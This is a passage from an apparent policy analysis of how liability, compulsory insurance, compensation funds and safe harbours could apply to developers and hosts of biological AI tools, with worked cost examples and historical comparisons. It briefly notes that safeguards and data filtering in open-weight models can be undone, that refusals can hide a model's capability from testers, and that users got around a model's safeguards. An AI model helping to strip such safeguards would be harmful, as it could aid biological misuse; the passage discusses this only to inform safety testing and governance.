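One option is to hold commercial distributors of open weights liable for misuse, whether they host downloads, sell access to a running copy or build the model into a product. These distributors may have more money and more control than the people who trained the model. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) describes similar forms of liability: product liability for companies that deploy modified models, and platform liability for hosts that run models without hardware-based checks. He also points out that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse.

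Under existing EU law, if a company builds a university's free model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, is liable for defects in the model. A repository that only offers downloads faces much less risk of liability. A distributor based in the EU generally becomes liable only if no responsible manufacturer or importer in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. In the hypothetical claim, if the start-up is European, the repository could name it and leave the case.

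Making the repository fully liable would give it a reason to ask developers for risk assessments, restrict the most dangerous tools and remove them when problems emerge. One repository could influence thousands of developers who are too small to sue. But it could not study every model it hosts. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the best-known repository, had more than two million public models by 2025. A cautious host facing unlimited liability for all of them might remove every biological model, including the harmless majority.

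Gomes argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards informal channels and foreign providers. A researcher who cannot find a model on a commercial repository may get it from a colleague or an offshore site that keeps no records. This risk is greatest for tools that many laboratories have already copied.

A narrower rule would make a host liable only if it kept distributing a tool after a competent body had warned it that the tool was dangerous. The host would then have a short list to watch, since the Global Risk Index rated only eight fully open-source tools Red. Breach would also be simpler for the families to prove, because they would need to show only that the host had received the warning and ignored it. They would still have to show that the technician downloaded the tool after the warning and could not easily have found it elsewhere.

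## Insurance, compensation funds and caps on liability

Compulsory liability insurance is meant to solve the judgment-proof problem by making a much richer company, the insurer, responsible for paying. The start-up in the hypothetical claim would then pay some of the cost of a disaster every year through its premiums, even if no disaster happened. However, insurers currently sell almost no cover of this kind, and most developers of biological AI tools have no revenue to pay for it.

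### How insurance puts a yearly price on a disaster

A law would first require developers to hold a set amount of insurance before releasing certain tools. A developer would apply to an insurer, who would assess what the tool can do, who can use it and what safeguards it has. The insurer would use this assessment to estimate the chance of a payout and set the premium, the price of a year's cover. Good safeguards would earn the developer a discount. The insurer would inspect the tool from time to time, and could raise the premium or refuse to renew the cover if the safeguards had stopped working.

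Insurers also have a reason to pay for safety research. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that American car insurers pay when cars crash, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers that cover biological work could likewise examine laboratories, as GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends.

In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $1 million a year without the safeguard and $500,000 with it. The safeguard would save the start-up $500,000 a year, which is a hundred times what it would save without insurance but only a quarter of what the safeguard costs.

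| Required cover | Premium without the safeguard | Premium with the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $500 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $40 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The saving equals the reduction in probability multiplied by the cover, so this safeguard pays for itself only if the cover exceeds $40 billion. A $200,000 safeguard that reduced the probability by the same amount would pay for itself if the cover exceeded $4 billion.

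Real premiums also include the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer charged double its expected payout, the discount would double too, and $20 billion of cover would be enough. But this assumes the insurer can tell how well the safeguard works. If it can't, it will charge everyone the same, and the safeguard won't lower the start-up's premium.

Liability insurance also has the same weaknesses as liability, because the insurer pays only if the start-up would have had to. If victims' families could prove their case after only one disaster in ten, an accurate premium would fall to a tenth of the figures in the table, and the safeguard would need $400 billion of cover to pay for itself. Compulsory insurance therefore works much better alongside a rule that makes the developer liable without proof of negligence.

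Annual premiums would also be a problem for open-weight models, because a developer could stop paying after the first year but couldn't recall the model. The law would have to require payment before release for the whole period of risk. Ten years of the $10 billion cover would cost about $10 million up front, ignoring interest. The developer of a hosted tool could pay year by year, and its insurer could inspect the logs. Insurance would therefore give developers a reason to keep control of risky tools, whereas negligence law can reward them for giving up control.

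### Pricing the risk of dangerous research

The most relevant proposal for biology predates today's AI tools. In 2012, researchers announced they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for some work of this kind and commissioned a study of its risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Gryphon quantified the risks but could describe the benefits only in words.

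Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, suggested a way to weigh a project's risks against its benefits without putting a dollar value on its discoveries. Experts would estimate the risk in dollars, and funders would add that sum to the project's cost. For example, suppose a project needs $1 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. Its expected harm is another $1 million, so reviewers would ask whether the science is worth $2 million, which is the kind of judgement they already make about ordinary grants.

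Either insurers or the state could set the price. If insurers set it, the law would make laboratories liable for accidents even if nobody was negligent, and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have a financial interest in estimating the risk accurately. If the state set it, a public body would assess each type of research and charge the laboratories that do it.

Farquhar and colleagues use the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, England, to illustrate the need for liability rules that don't require proof of negligence. Poorly maintained drains caused the outbreak, but prosecutors could not show that any specific party had been negligent. Farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs.

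Insurance seems best suited to accidents. If a terrorist used information from a published paper, deciding who was liable would take a long legal dispute, and unclear liability could deter researchers from useful work. A central charge avoids this because nobody has to trace the harm afterwards. It is therefore the better option for biological AI tools, where the main worry is misuse by strangers. It could also cover a university group that gives its model away, since the funder could pay the charge as part of the grant.

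Several of the objections that the authors raise against their own plan apply with equal or greater force to AI tools:

- **Cost.** Universities currently impose these risks on the public for free, so any charge is a new expense. The authors suggest raising research budgets to compensate. The payment would still influence which projects get funded, because riskier ones would use up more of the budget.
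- **Reporting.** A laboratory that expects to pay more after an accident has a reason to hide it. The authors would consider banning premium increases after a report, or leaving recent accidents out of the calculation, though either would make the price less accurate.
- **Bureaucracy.** Assessing every project separately would be slow, so a public body could set one price for a whole category. But if every protein design tool costs the same, a developer gets nothing for adding a safeguard. The categories would need to reflect safeguards and the method of release as well as the tool's abilities.
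- **Relocation.** Researchers might move to countries without a charge. The authors think many would rather stay at leading laboratories, and that top journals could require proof of insurance. That check would come too late for a model whose developers had already posted the weights online.

Estimating the risk is harder. Gryphon could start from incomplete records of laboratory accidents, but no comparable record exists for misuse of biological AI tools. Political pressure could also push the estimate up or down. Farquhar and colleagues reply that funders already make implicit guesses about such risks, and that an explicit number can at least be challenged. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weak reason to charge a university $10 million based on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

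No insurer or reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) could pay for a global pandemic. One proposal is therefore to cap liability at an explicit figure and leave the most extreme risks to regulators. A cap might persuade insurers to enter the market, but it also limits how much a company gains by being careful. With liability capped at $10 billion, the start-up still saves only $500,000 by being careful.

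### What insurers currently do

Even the richest AI companies cannot buy enough insurance. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, quotes the head of the AI insurer Testudo, who thinks the largest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, so covering the $40 billion in the example would take 800 such policies.

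Ordinary business policies have covered many AI losses by default, because nobody had thought to exclude them. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still covered in this "silent" way. But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published three exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which would make no difference to an outbreak claim. The third applies to the part of a policy that covers a company's products.

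The exclusions are optional, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes, and many existing policies should still cover AI losses. The exclusions' effect on biological tools is uncertain, because a model that writes new protein sequences seems to be generative AI, but one that only predicts the effect of a mutation may not be. American courts tend to read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

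WR Berkley, an American insurer, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". In the hypothetical outbreak, this could leave the university uninsured because its technician used an AI tool, and the DNA supplier uninsured because a customer used one. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG and Great American have also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG had no immediate plans to do so.

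Insurers mainly fear that many claims will arrive at once. They can absorb a large loss at one company because most of their other customers will have a normal year. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could survive a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). An epidemic is a severe version of the same problem because a single pathogen release could injure people in every country where the insurer does business.

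Other parts of the market are extending cover to AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover certain AI failures, though a policy worth $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber cover would be of little use in an outbreak, because it mostly concerns data, fraud and computer systems. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes specialist insurers and start-ups moving to fill the gaps in cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

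In an outbreak, a policy's disease exclusions may matter more than its AI exclusions. The Lloyd's Market Association's model clause *LMA5399*, which predates the AI forms, excludes liability connected with a communicable disease, or even the fear of one, regardless of what else contributed. A start-up with this clause in its policy would have no cover for the families' claims, even if the policy didn't mention AI. The clause would probably not apply to a toxin, because toxins don't spread from one victim to the next.

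Recent disease clauses are narrower. Lloyd's Market Association's *New Contingency Reinsurance Endorsements Published* (2026) announced a clause for reinsurance of cancelled events. The association has also published wording for employers' liability reinsurance that treats communicable disease as part of occupational disease, which could affect the technician's colleagues but not members of the public. Disputes over Covid-19 show how much depends on the wording. In a 2026 English case that Hay and Dhar describe, companies failed to recover about €160 million of pandemic losses, partly because an insurer's willingness "in principle" to agree a clause was not an agreement.

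Terrorism insurance may not cover a deliberate biological release. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares insurers' losses from attacks that it certifies as terrorism. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on broadly the same terms as the rest of a policy, so a policy that excludes disease generally can exclude a biological attack too. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the Treasury publishes an imaginary attack scenario every year and asks insurers what it would cost them. It would be worth copying this exercise with a scenario in which someone misuses a biological AI tool, because it would show how much cover exists without requiring anyone to buy more.

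### Vaccine makers and the 1986 compensation programme

In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits blaming a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for their children's injuries. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the lawsuits led two of the three domestic manufacturers to leave the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

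Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must apply to a federal compensation programme before they can sue the manufacturer. The government is the defendant, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If they suffered an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. The programme pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, plus costs such as medical care. A tax on vaccines, currently 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, funds the awards. Claimants can reject the result and sue, but the Court held in *Bruesewitz* that they can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

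The programme seems to have been compatible with innovation. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites a 2004 study by Finkelstein that linked three policies meant to increase vaccine use, including the compensation programme, to a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials for new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so the combined figure does not isolate the effect of legal protection.

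The most useful feature of a compensation fund for biological AI would be a presumption of causation. The fund could pay victims once investigators conclude that an outbreak was probably artificial, without waiting for a court to identify the AI tool and the missing safeguard.

Funding it would be much harder. Americans receive huge numbers of vaccine doses every year, and each one is taxed. A free model has no price to tax, and a 75-cent fee on each of 100,000 downloads would raise only $75,000. The money would have to come from a related industry, such as cloud computing or synthetic DNA, or from the government. Vaccine injuries also occur separately and at a fairly steady rate, so a fund's payouts are fairly predictable, whereas an outbreak could empty the fund in a week.

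Giving developers of biological AI tools the same legal protection as vaccine makers would be riskier still. Vaccine makers were protected from much of their liability, but they still had to show the Food and Drug Administration that each vaccine was safe and effective before selling it. Biological AI tools have no equivalent regulator. Vaccine makers had also faced lawsuits and were leaving a market that public health depended on. Developers of biological AI tools have not yet faced such lawsuits, so there is little case for shielding them in the same way.

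### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for nuclear accidents before most of the nuclear industry existed. Private companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement, which combines ordinary insurance with a promise by every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at any other reactor.

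| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million |
| Shared payments after an accident | Owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The total is about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing above it. In return, reactor owners accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, must give up most of their legal defences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* notes that claims can include incidents caused by theft or sabotage. Because owners are liable, victims know whom to claim against and don't have to work out which contractor was at fault. Responsibility for biological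 AI tools is just as divided, so naming one payer in advance may be the most valuable idea in the Act.

Power stations can afford the insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million of cover. At that rate, the start-up's $10 billion of cover would cost $22 million a year, compared with $1 million in the example. The comparison is rough, because the first $500 million also covers small accidents and higher layers should cost less per dollar of cover. Still, it suggests that insurers might charge far more than a calculation based on the trillion-dollar disaster alone would imply.

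No accident has required the shared payments. Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurance pools about $71 million, well within the first layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The liability cap for a similar accident involving three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims could wait years for the money, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year.

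Critics call the cap a subsidy, since it spares the industry the cost of its worst accidents. In the worked example, it would also weaken the start-up's incentive to add the safeguard. If the start-up had cover equal to the entire $16.3 billion, the safeguard would lower its premium by $815,000, less than half of what the safeguard costs. Farquhar and colleagues object that reactor owners don't have to set the shared payments aside in advance, so one accident could strain the whole industry. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money at the start and lose it if the disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) makes a similar proposal for frontier AI.

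Several writers want to adapt the nuclear model to large AI companies. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a plan for AI companies to share liability, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) argues for a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, that would enforce standards and review incidents. One of its co-authors founded an AI insurance company and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

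A shared fund would rely heavily on its members to monitor one another. Suppose five AI companies promise to share a $40 billion payout equally. If one of them installs the $2 million safeguard, the group's expected payments fall by $2 million a year, but that company saves only $400,000. It will refuse unless its partners make the safeguard a condition of membership or charge careless members more. They have good reason to do so, but they are also its competitors and might use the same power to keep out a new rival.

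Such a pool could make sense for companies whose AI agents operate biological tools, because they have the money and can see much of what users do. It would not work for the tools' developers. The nuclear regulator knows where all 95 reactors are and can withdraw their licences, and each reactor earns money from electricity. Nobody licenses biological AI tools, and anyone can publish an adapted copy. If the developers of the thirteen tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red each promised $158 million, they would raise about $2 billion on paper, but a university group could never pay its share, and no university would sign such a promise for a model it was giving away.

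### Suppliers of materials for medical implants

Liability can damage an industry by falling on a supplier with little stake in it, as happened with jaw implants. Vitek, the leading American maker, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each device and earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. According to Galasso and Luo, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

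DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Some of the others had also faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Suppliers earned so little from implants that they lost almost nothing by leaving the market.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants to capture only the effect on products that had not caused the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell at American companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily find other suppliers. This supports Galasso and Luo's explanation, because a general loss of confidence in implants should have affected both groups.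 Patenting of the raw materials did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year at least, but did not estimate the injuries that greater caution might have prevented.

Liability discouraged innovation in the implant study, but Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies found it encouraged innovation on average, because companies facing more liability also invest in safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their later paper on medical devices, found that lawsuits reduced new products in the categories involved but not in others. The effect was worse for implants because so many products depended on the same few suppliers.

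Biological AI has suppliers like this too. A large model repository earns little or nothing from protein models, and a cloud company would lose little revenue if its academic biology customers left. If either faced lawsuits on DuPont's scale, it could drop biology with as little loss of revenue as DuPont had when it dropped implants. Developers of widely used base models such as ESM-2 might do the same. The university in the hypothetical claim earns nothing from a free model but has more money than anyone else the families could sue, so its lawyers might reasonably advise it to stop researchers from publishing any biological models.

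In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually after four or five years, although Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a precise measure of the law's effect. A similar exemption could protect repositories and cloud companies that play no part in developing a biological tool, unless they ignore an official warning about it. Developers should not get the same protection automatically. DuPont sold a plastic used in many industries and had no say in how Vitek designed its implants, whereas the developer of a high-concern tool decides what to train it to do and whether to publish its weights.

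## Legal protection in return for testing and reporting

A safe harbour is a rule that limits legal exposure for a party that meets stated conditions. The 1998 exemption for implant suppliers was easy to qualify for, because a supplier mainly had to stay out of designing and making the implant. Recent proposals would require more from AI developers, who would let outsiders test their models and would fix the dangers those outsiders found, in return for less risk from lawsuits.

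### How liability can discourage testing

If a developer tests a model and finds a danger, its report is evidence that it foresaw the misuse, and American courts would normally make the developer hand that report over. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to test less, write less down, or have its lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential. A developer that doesn't test can still be held liable, because a court can decide that a careful developer would have tested even if few others do.

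Suppose an AI company with $100 billion in assets has a tool with the same 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a trillion-dollar disaster. If the company never tests the tool, the families would have a 30% chance of winning everything it owns after a disaster, so its expected damages are $3 million a year. If it tests the tool, finds the danger and releases the tool unchanged, the test report raises the families' chances to 60% and the expected damages to $6 million a year.

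If the company instead adds the $2 million safeguard, the chance of a disaster halves. The report still helps the families' case, but the safeguard helps the company's defense, so suppose the families' chance of winning returns to 30%. Expected damages fall to $1.5 million, and the safeguard brings the total cost to $3.5 million. Not testing is still cheapest for the company, even though testing and adding the safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million of harm.

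A safe harbour can change that by reducing the damages a company owes if it tests and acts on the results. It would do almost nothing for the start-up with $100 million, because protection is worth no more than the liability it removes, apart from saved legal fees. The start-up's expected damages are a thousandth of the large company's, so not testing costs it $3,000 a year, and even complete immunity would not persuade it to spend $2 million on testing.

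It is hard to know how many tests the fear of lawsuits has prevented, because nobody records the tests that don't happen. Small academic groups probably skip testing because they lack the staff, rather than because they fear being sued. The largest AI companies do test their models, and some publish the results despite the legal risk. Liability probably influences smaller decisions inside those companies more, such as whether to commission one more test or put a worrying result in writing.

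### Choices in designing a safe harbour

Somebody first has to decide which tests a tool must pass. If legislators write the tests into a statute, they will soon be out of date. An agency can revise them more easily if it has the experts. Developers know their models best, but they also gain the most from an easy standard. In biology, the choice of test could also decide whether a tool passes. The language models in the trial by Hong and colleagues might have passed a standard based on laboratory work and failed one based on written questions.

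The tester's independence matters as much as the standard. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. According to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Testers also need enough access to find problems, and their own legal protection if a developer's terms of use forbid the probing a safety test requires.

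A developer should also have to act on what the testers find. If testing alone earned protection, a company could discover a serious danger, release the tool anyway and be safer from lawsuits than before. But no useful tool could qualify if the developer had to remove every possible danger. A workable rule would set a maximum level of risk and require the developer to have the tool tested again after fixing it. If the model's weights will be public, the fix has to be made before release and survive attempts to undo it. The data filtering in Evo 2 only partly survived such attempts.

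Protection can take several forms. Immunity blocks the families' claim, and a cap limits what they can recover. A presumption of care requires a court to assume that the developer was careful unless the families prove otherwise. An evidence shield keeps the test results out of court but lets the families sue using other evidence. The table applies each form to the $100 billion company after it has tested the tool and added the safeguard. The figures for the families' chances are guesses.

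| Protection | Families' chance of winning | Most they could recover | Company's yearly cost, including the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $100 billion | $3.5 million |
| Evidence shield | 15% | $100 billion | $2.75 million |
| Presumption of care | 10% | $100 billion | $2.5 million |
| Cap of $20 billion | 30% | $20 billion | $2.3 million |
| Immunity | 0% | Nothing | $2 million |

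All four protections bring the cost below the $3 million that the company expects to pay if it never tests. The evidence shield would therefore be enough in this example, and it takes the least from the families, while immunity gives the company more protection than necessary.

Finally, a developer should lose its protection if it lies to the tester or ignores a later warning. A significant change to the model should trigger a new test. This matters a great deal in biology, where more than a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of earlier ones. If someone retrains a tested model on the viral data that its developers left out, the original test reveals little about the new version, so whoever retrained it should not inherit the protection.

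### SecureBio's proposal for biological testing

The proposal closest to this problem is *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026 by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.5. The title refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access so that they could strengthen their defences. When it released a later model, Fable, to the public, officials worried that users could get around the safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions.

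SecureBio wants the government to have a better procedure before a model reaches a comparable level in biology. Some developers already let outside organisations test their models, but the companies often decide what the tests cover, and nobody requires them to act on the findings. SecureBio proposes compulsory independent biological testing for any model that the federal government buys or deploys. It also proposes liability protection for developers that submit their models to testing and address the risks testers identify.

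The proposal's main strength is its second condition, which would require developers to reduce the danger as well as measure it. But SecureBio doesn't specify what counts as addressing a risk, or whether the protection would be immunity, a cap on liability or something weaker. How much victims would lose depends on these details. SecureBio evaluates models and develops tests for them, so it could gain work from the policy.

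The proposal concerns frontier models, and its tests are better suited to them than to specialised tools. BioTIER, one of the suggested tests, checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless questions. A protein design tool does not converse with users, so testers would instead have to measure what it can design, which is harder to do safely and has no agreed pass mark.

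Refusals can also mislead testers about what a model can do. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors on SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several tests, because they decline risky questions. A low score may be fair for a model that stays on the developer's servers. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should measure the model with its refusals switched off, since users may be able to remove them.

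### California's and Virginia's verification schemes

California considered a safe harbour but then passed a much weaker measure. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes an early draft in which the state's Attorney General would have appointed private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a legal presumption could have protected developers of certified models from lawsuits.

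The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to use these auditors, who can charge them market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

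That clause gives a developer something to show a jury, but it doesn't solve the problem of incriminating test results. It covers the fact that an audit took place, whether or not the developer passed or fixed anything. It also doesn't keep the auditor's findings out of court, so a report of dangers that the developer ignored could help the families. The developer's only explicit reassurance is that failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

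The audits could easily leave out biology too. The law defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a company could pass without anyone testing what its model can do with a viral genome.

CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says his law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January, although the agency has another year to write the criteria.

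California is right to deal with auditors before it considers protecting developers. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct and enough resources for complex audits. A safe harbour that relied on such auditors would give developers legal protection in return for tests that could not be relied on.

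Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to SecureBio, a 2026 law directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible. Developers would volunteer for checks against safety benchmarks, and those that passed would earn a seal of approval. SecureBio's account mentions no protection from lawsuits. A hospital might prefer an AI system with a seal, but a scientist choosing a free protein model has much less reason to care about one.

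Ohio has a similar bill, and Connecticut has a pilot programme. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed SB 813, warned that developers could face conflicting standards in different states. Even if a state offered real legal protection, it might not hold after an outbreak, because victims could live anywhere and a court applying another state's law might not recognise a Californian presumption. Only Congress could give developers dependable protection across the country.

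### The White House recommendation on cyber incidents

In November 2026 the Trump administration recommended legal relief to encourage reporting of cyberattacks, but accounts differ on who would benefit. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met on 12 November. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, cites an unnamed official and describes the policy as a way to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. Government agencies would limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer.

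Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which carries a Reuters report, likewise describes options to help critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, come forward without fear of legal consequences. It separately covers national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

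The second reading is better supported, because Geller quotes a statement on the relief and Reuters cites one from the administration. The recommendation therefore seems to protect organisations that suffer AI-driven attacks, which could include AI companies. It doesn't appear to excuse a developer whose model attacks someone else.

The recommendation covers only cyber incidents, so it wouldn't protect a developer whose tool contributes to an outbreak. It is also narrower than a safe harbour from lawsuits, because regulators can decide not to penalise a bank but can't remove its customers' right to sue.

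A later version could cover biology. At its first meeting, in October, the task force agreed to address biosecurity risks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also planned a system for AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Faster reports would be useful, since Reuters noted that OpenAI and other companies had disclosed some incidents involving their AI agents weeks or months late, and a few only after independent researchers had discovered them. These delays show a reporting problem, but they don't show that fear of liability caused it.

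### Evidence from existing schemes

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their anti-terrorism products failed. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the product works and whether the seller would withhold it without protection. If the department approves, it caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance it requires the seller to carry, and courts can't award punitive damages. A seller with stronger evidence can earn a presumption that it isn't liable at all, which victims can overcome only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. These protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an attack was an act of terrorism.

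The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security arrangements at sports stadiums. Companies value the protection, but the number of approvals doesn't show how many of them would have been unavailable without it, or how well they would work in an attack.

Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the venue's owner, MGM Resorts, argued that the Act protected it because it had hired an approved security company. It sued more than 1,000 victims to get a ruling. In 2019 MGM agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, which left the question undecided. The case shows that a company may try to extend a safe harbour beyond the product the government examined.

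A company that makes software for screening DNA orders might qualify under the Act because its product is meant to stop attacks, but the maker of a general protein design tool almost certainly would not. The Act's insurance requirement would still be worth copying, since it ensures that victims can recover some compensation.

Aviation offers better evidence about reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which had no power over their licences,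 took over the reports in 1976.

NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns from a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports, so people will admit mistakes in large numbers if they trust the organization that receives their reports.

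This scheme takes almost nothing away from victims, because it limits a regulator's penalties and does not restrict lawsuits. Its reliance on a regulator also makes it harder to copy for biological AI. Pilots report partly because they could lose their licences, but developers of protein models are not licensed. Still, a trusted body without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses, such as repeated attempts to defeat a safeguard, from companies that host biological AI tools. Keeping these reports confidential would also avoid publishing details that might help the next attacker.

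Aviation law also keeps some evidence out of court. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its view of the probable cause. Victims can't use that conclusion in a damages claim, but they can use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for biological AI could exclude an evaluator's overall risk rating from court while letting victims' families learn which version the evaluator tested and what the developer changed afterwards.

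Experience with cybersecurity is less encouraging. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats with one another and the government. Serbu (2015) reported that, while the White House was promoting such protection, the Department of Homeland Security admitted that settling the legal questions wouldn't automatically persuade companies to share their data. Companies may also worry about their reputation, trade secrets or the cost of preparing a report.

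### Whether victims would give up too much

Critics of safe harbours fear that developers will get real protection in return for a weak test. If a law granted immunity to any developer that completed a cheap checklist, the $100 billion company would save about $3 million a year in expected damages and have no financial reason to add the safeguard. The chance of a disaster would stay at 1 in 10,000, but the families would be worse off than without the law, because they would lose their 30% chance of recovering up to $100 billion if one happened.

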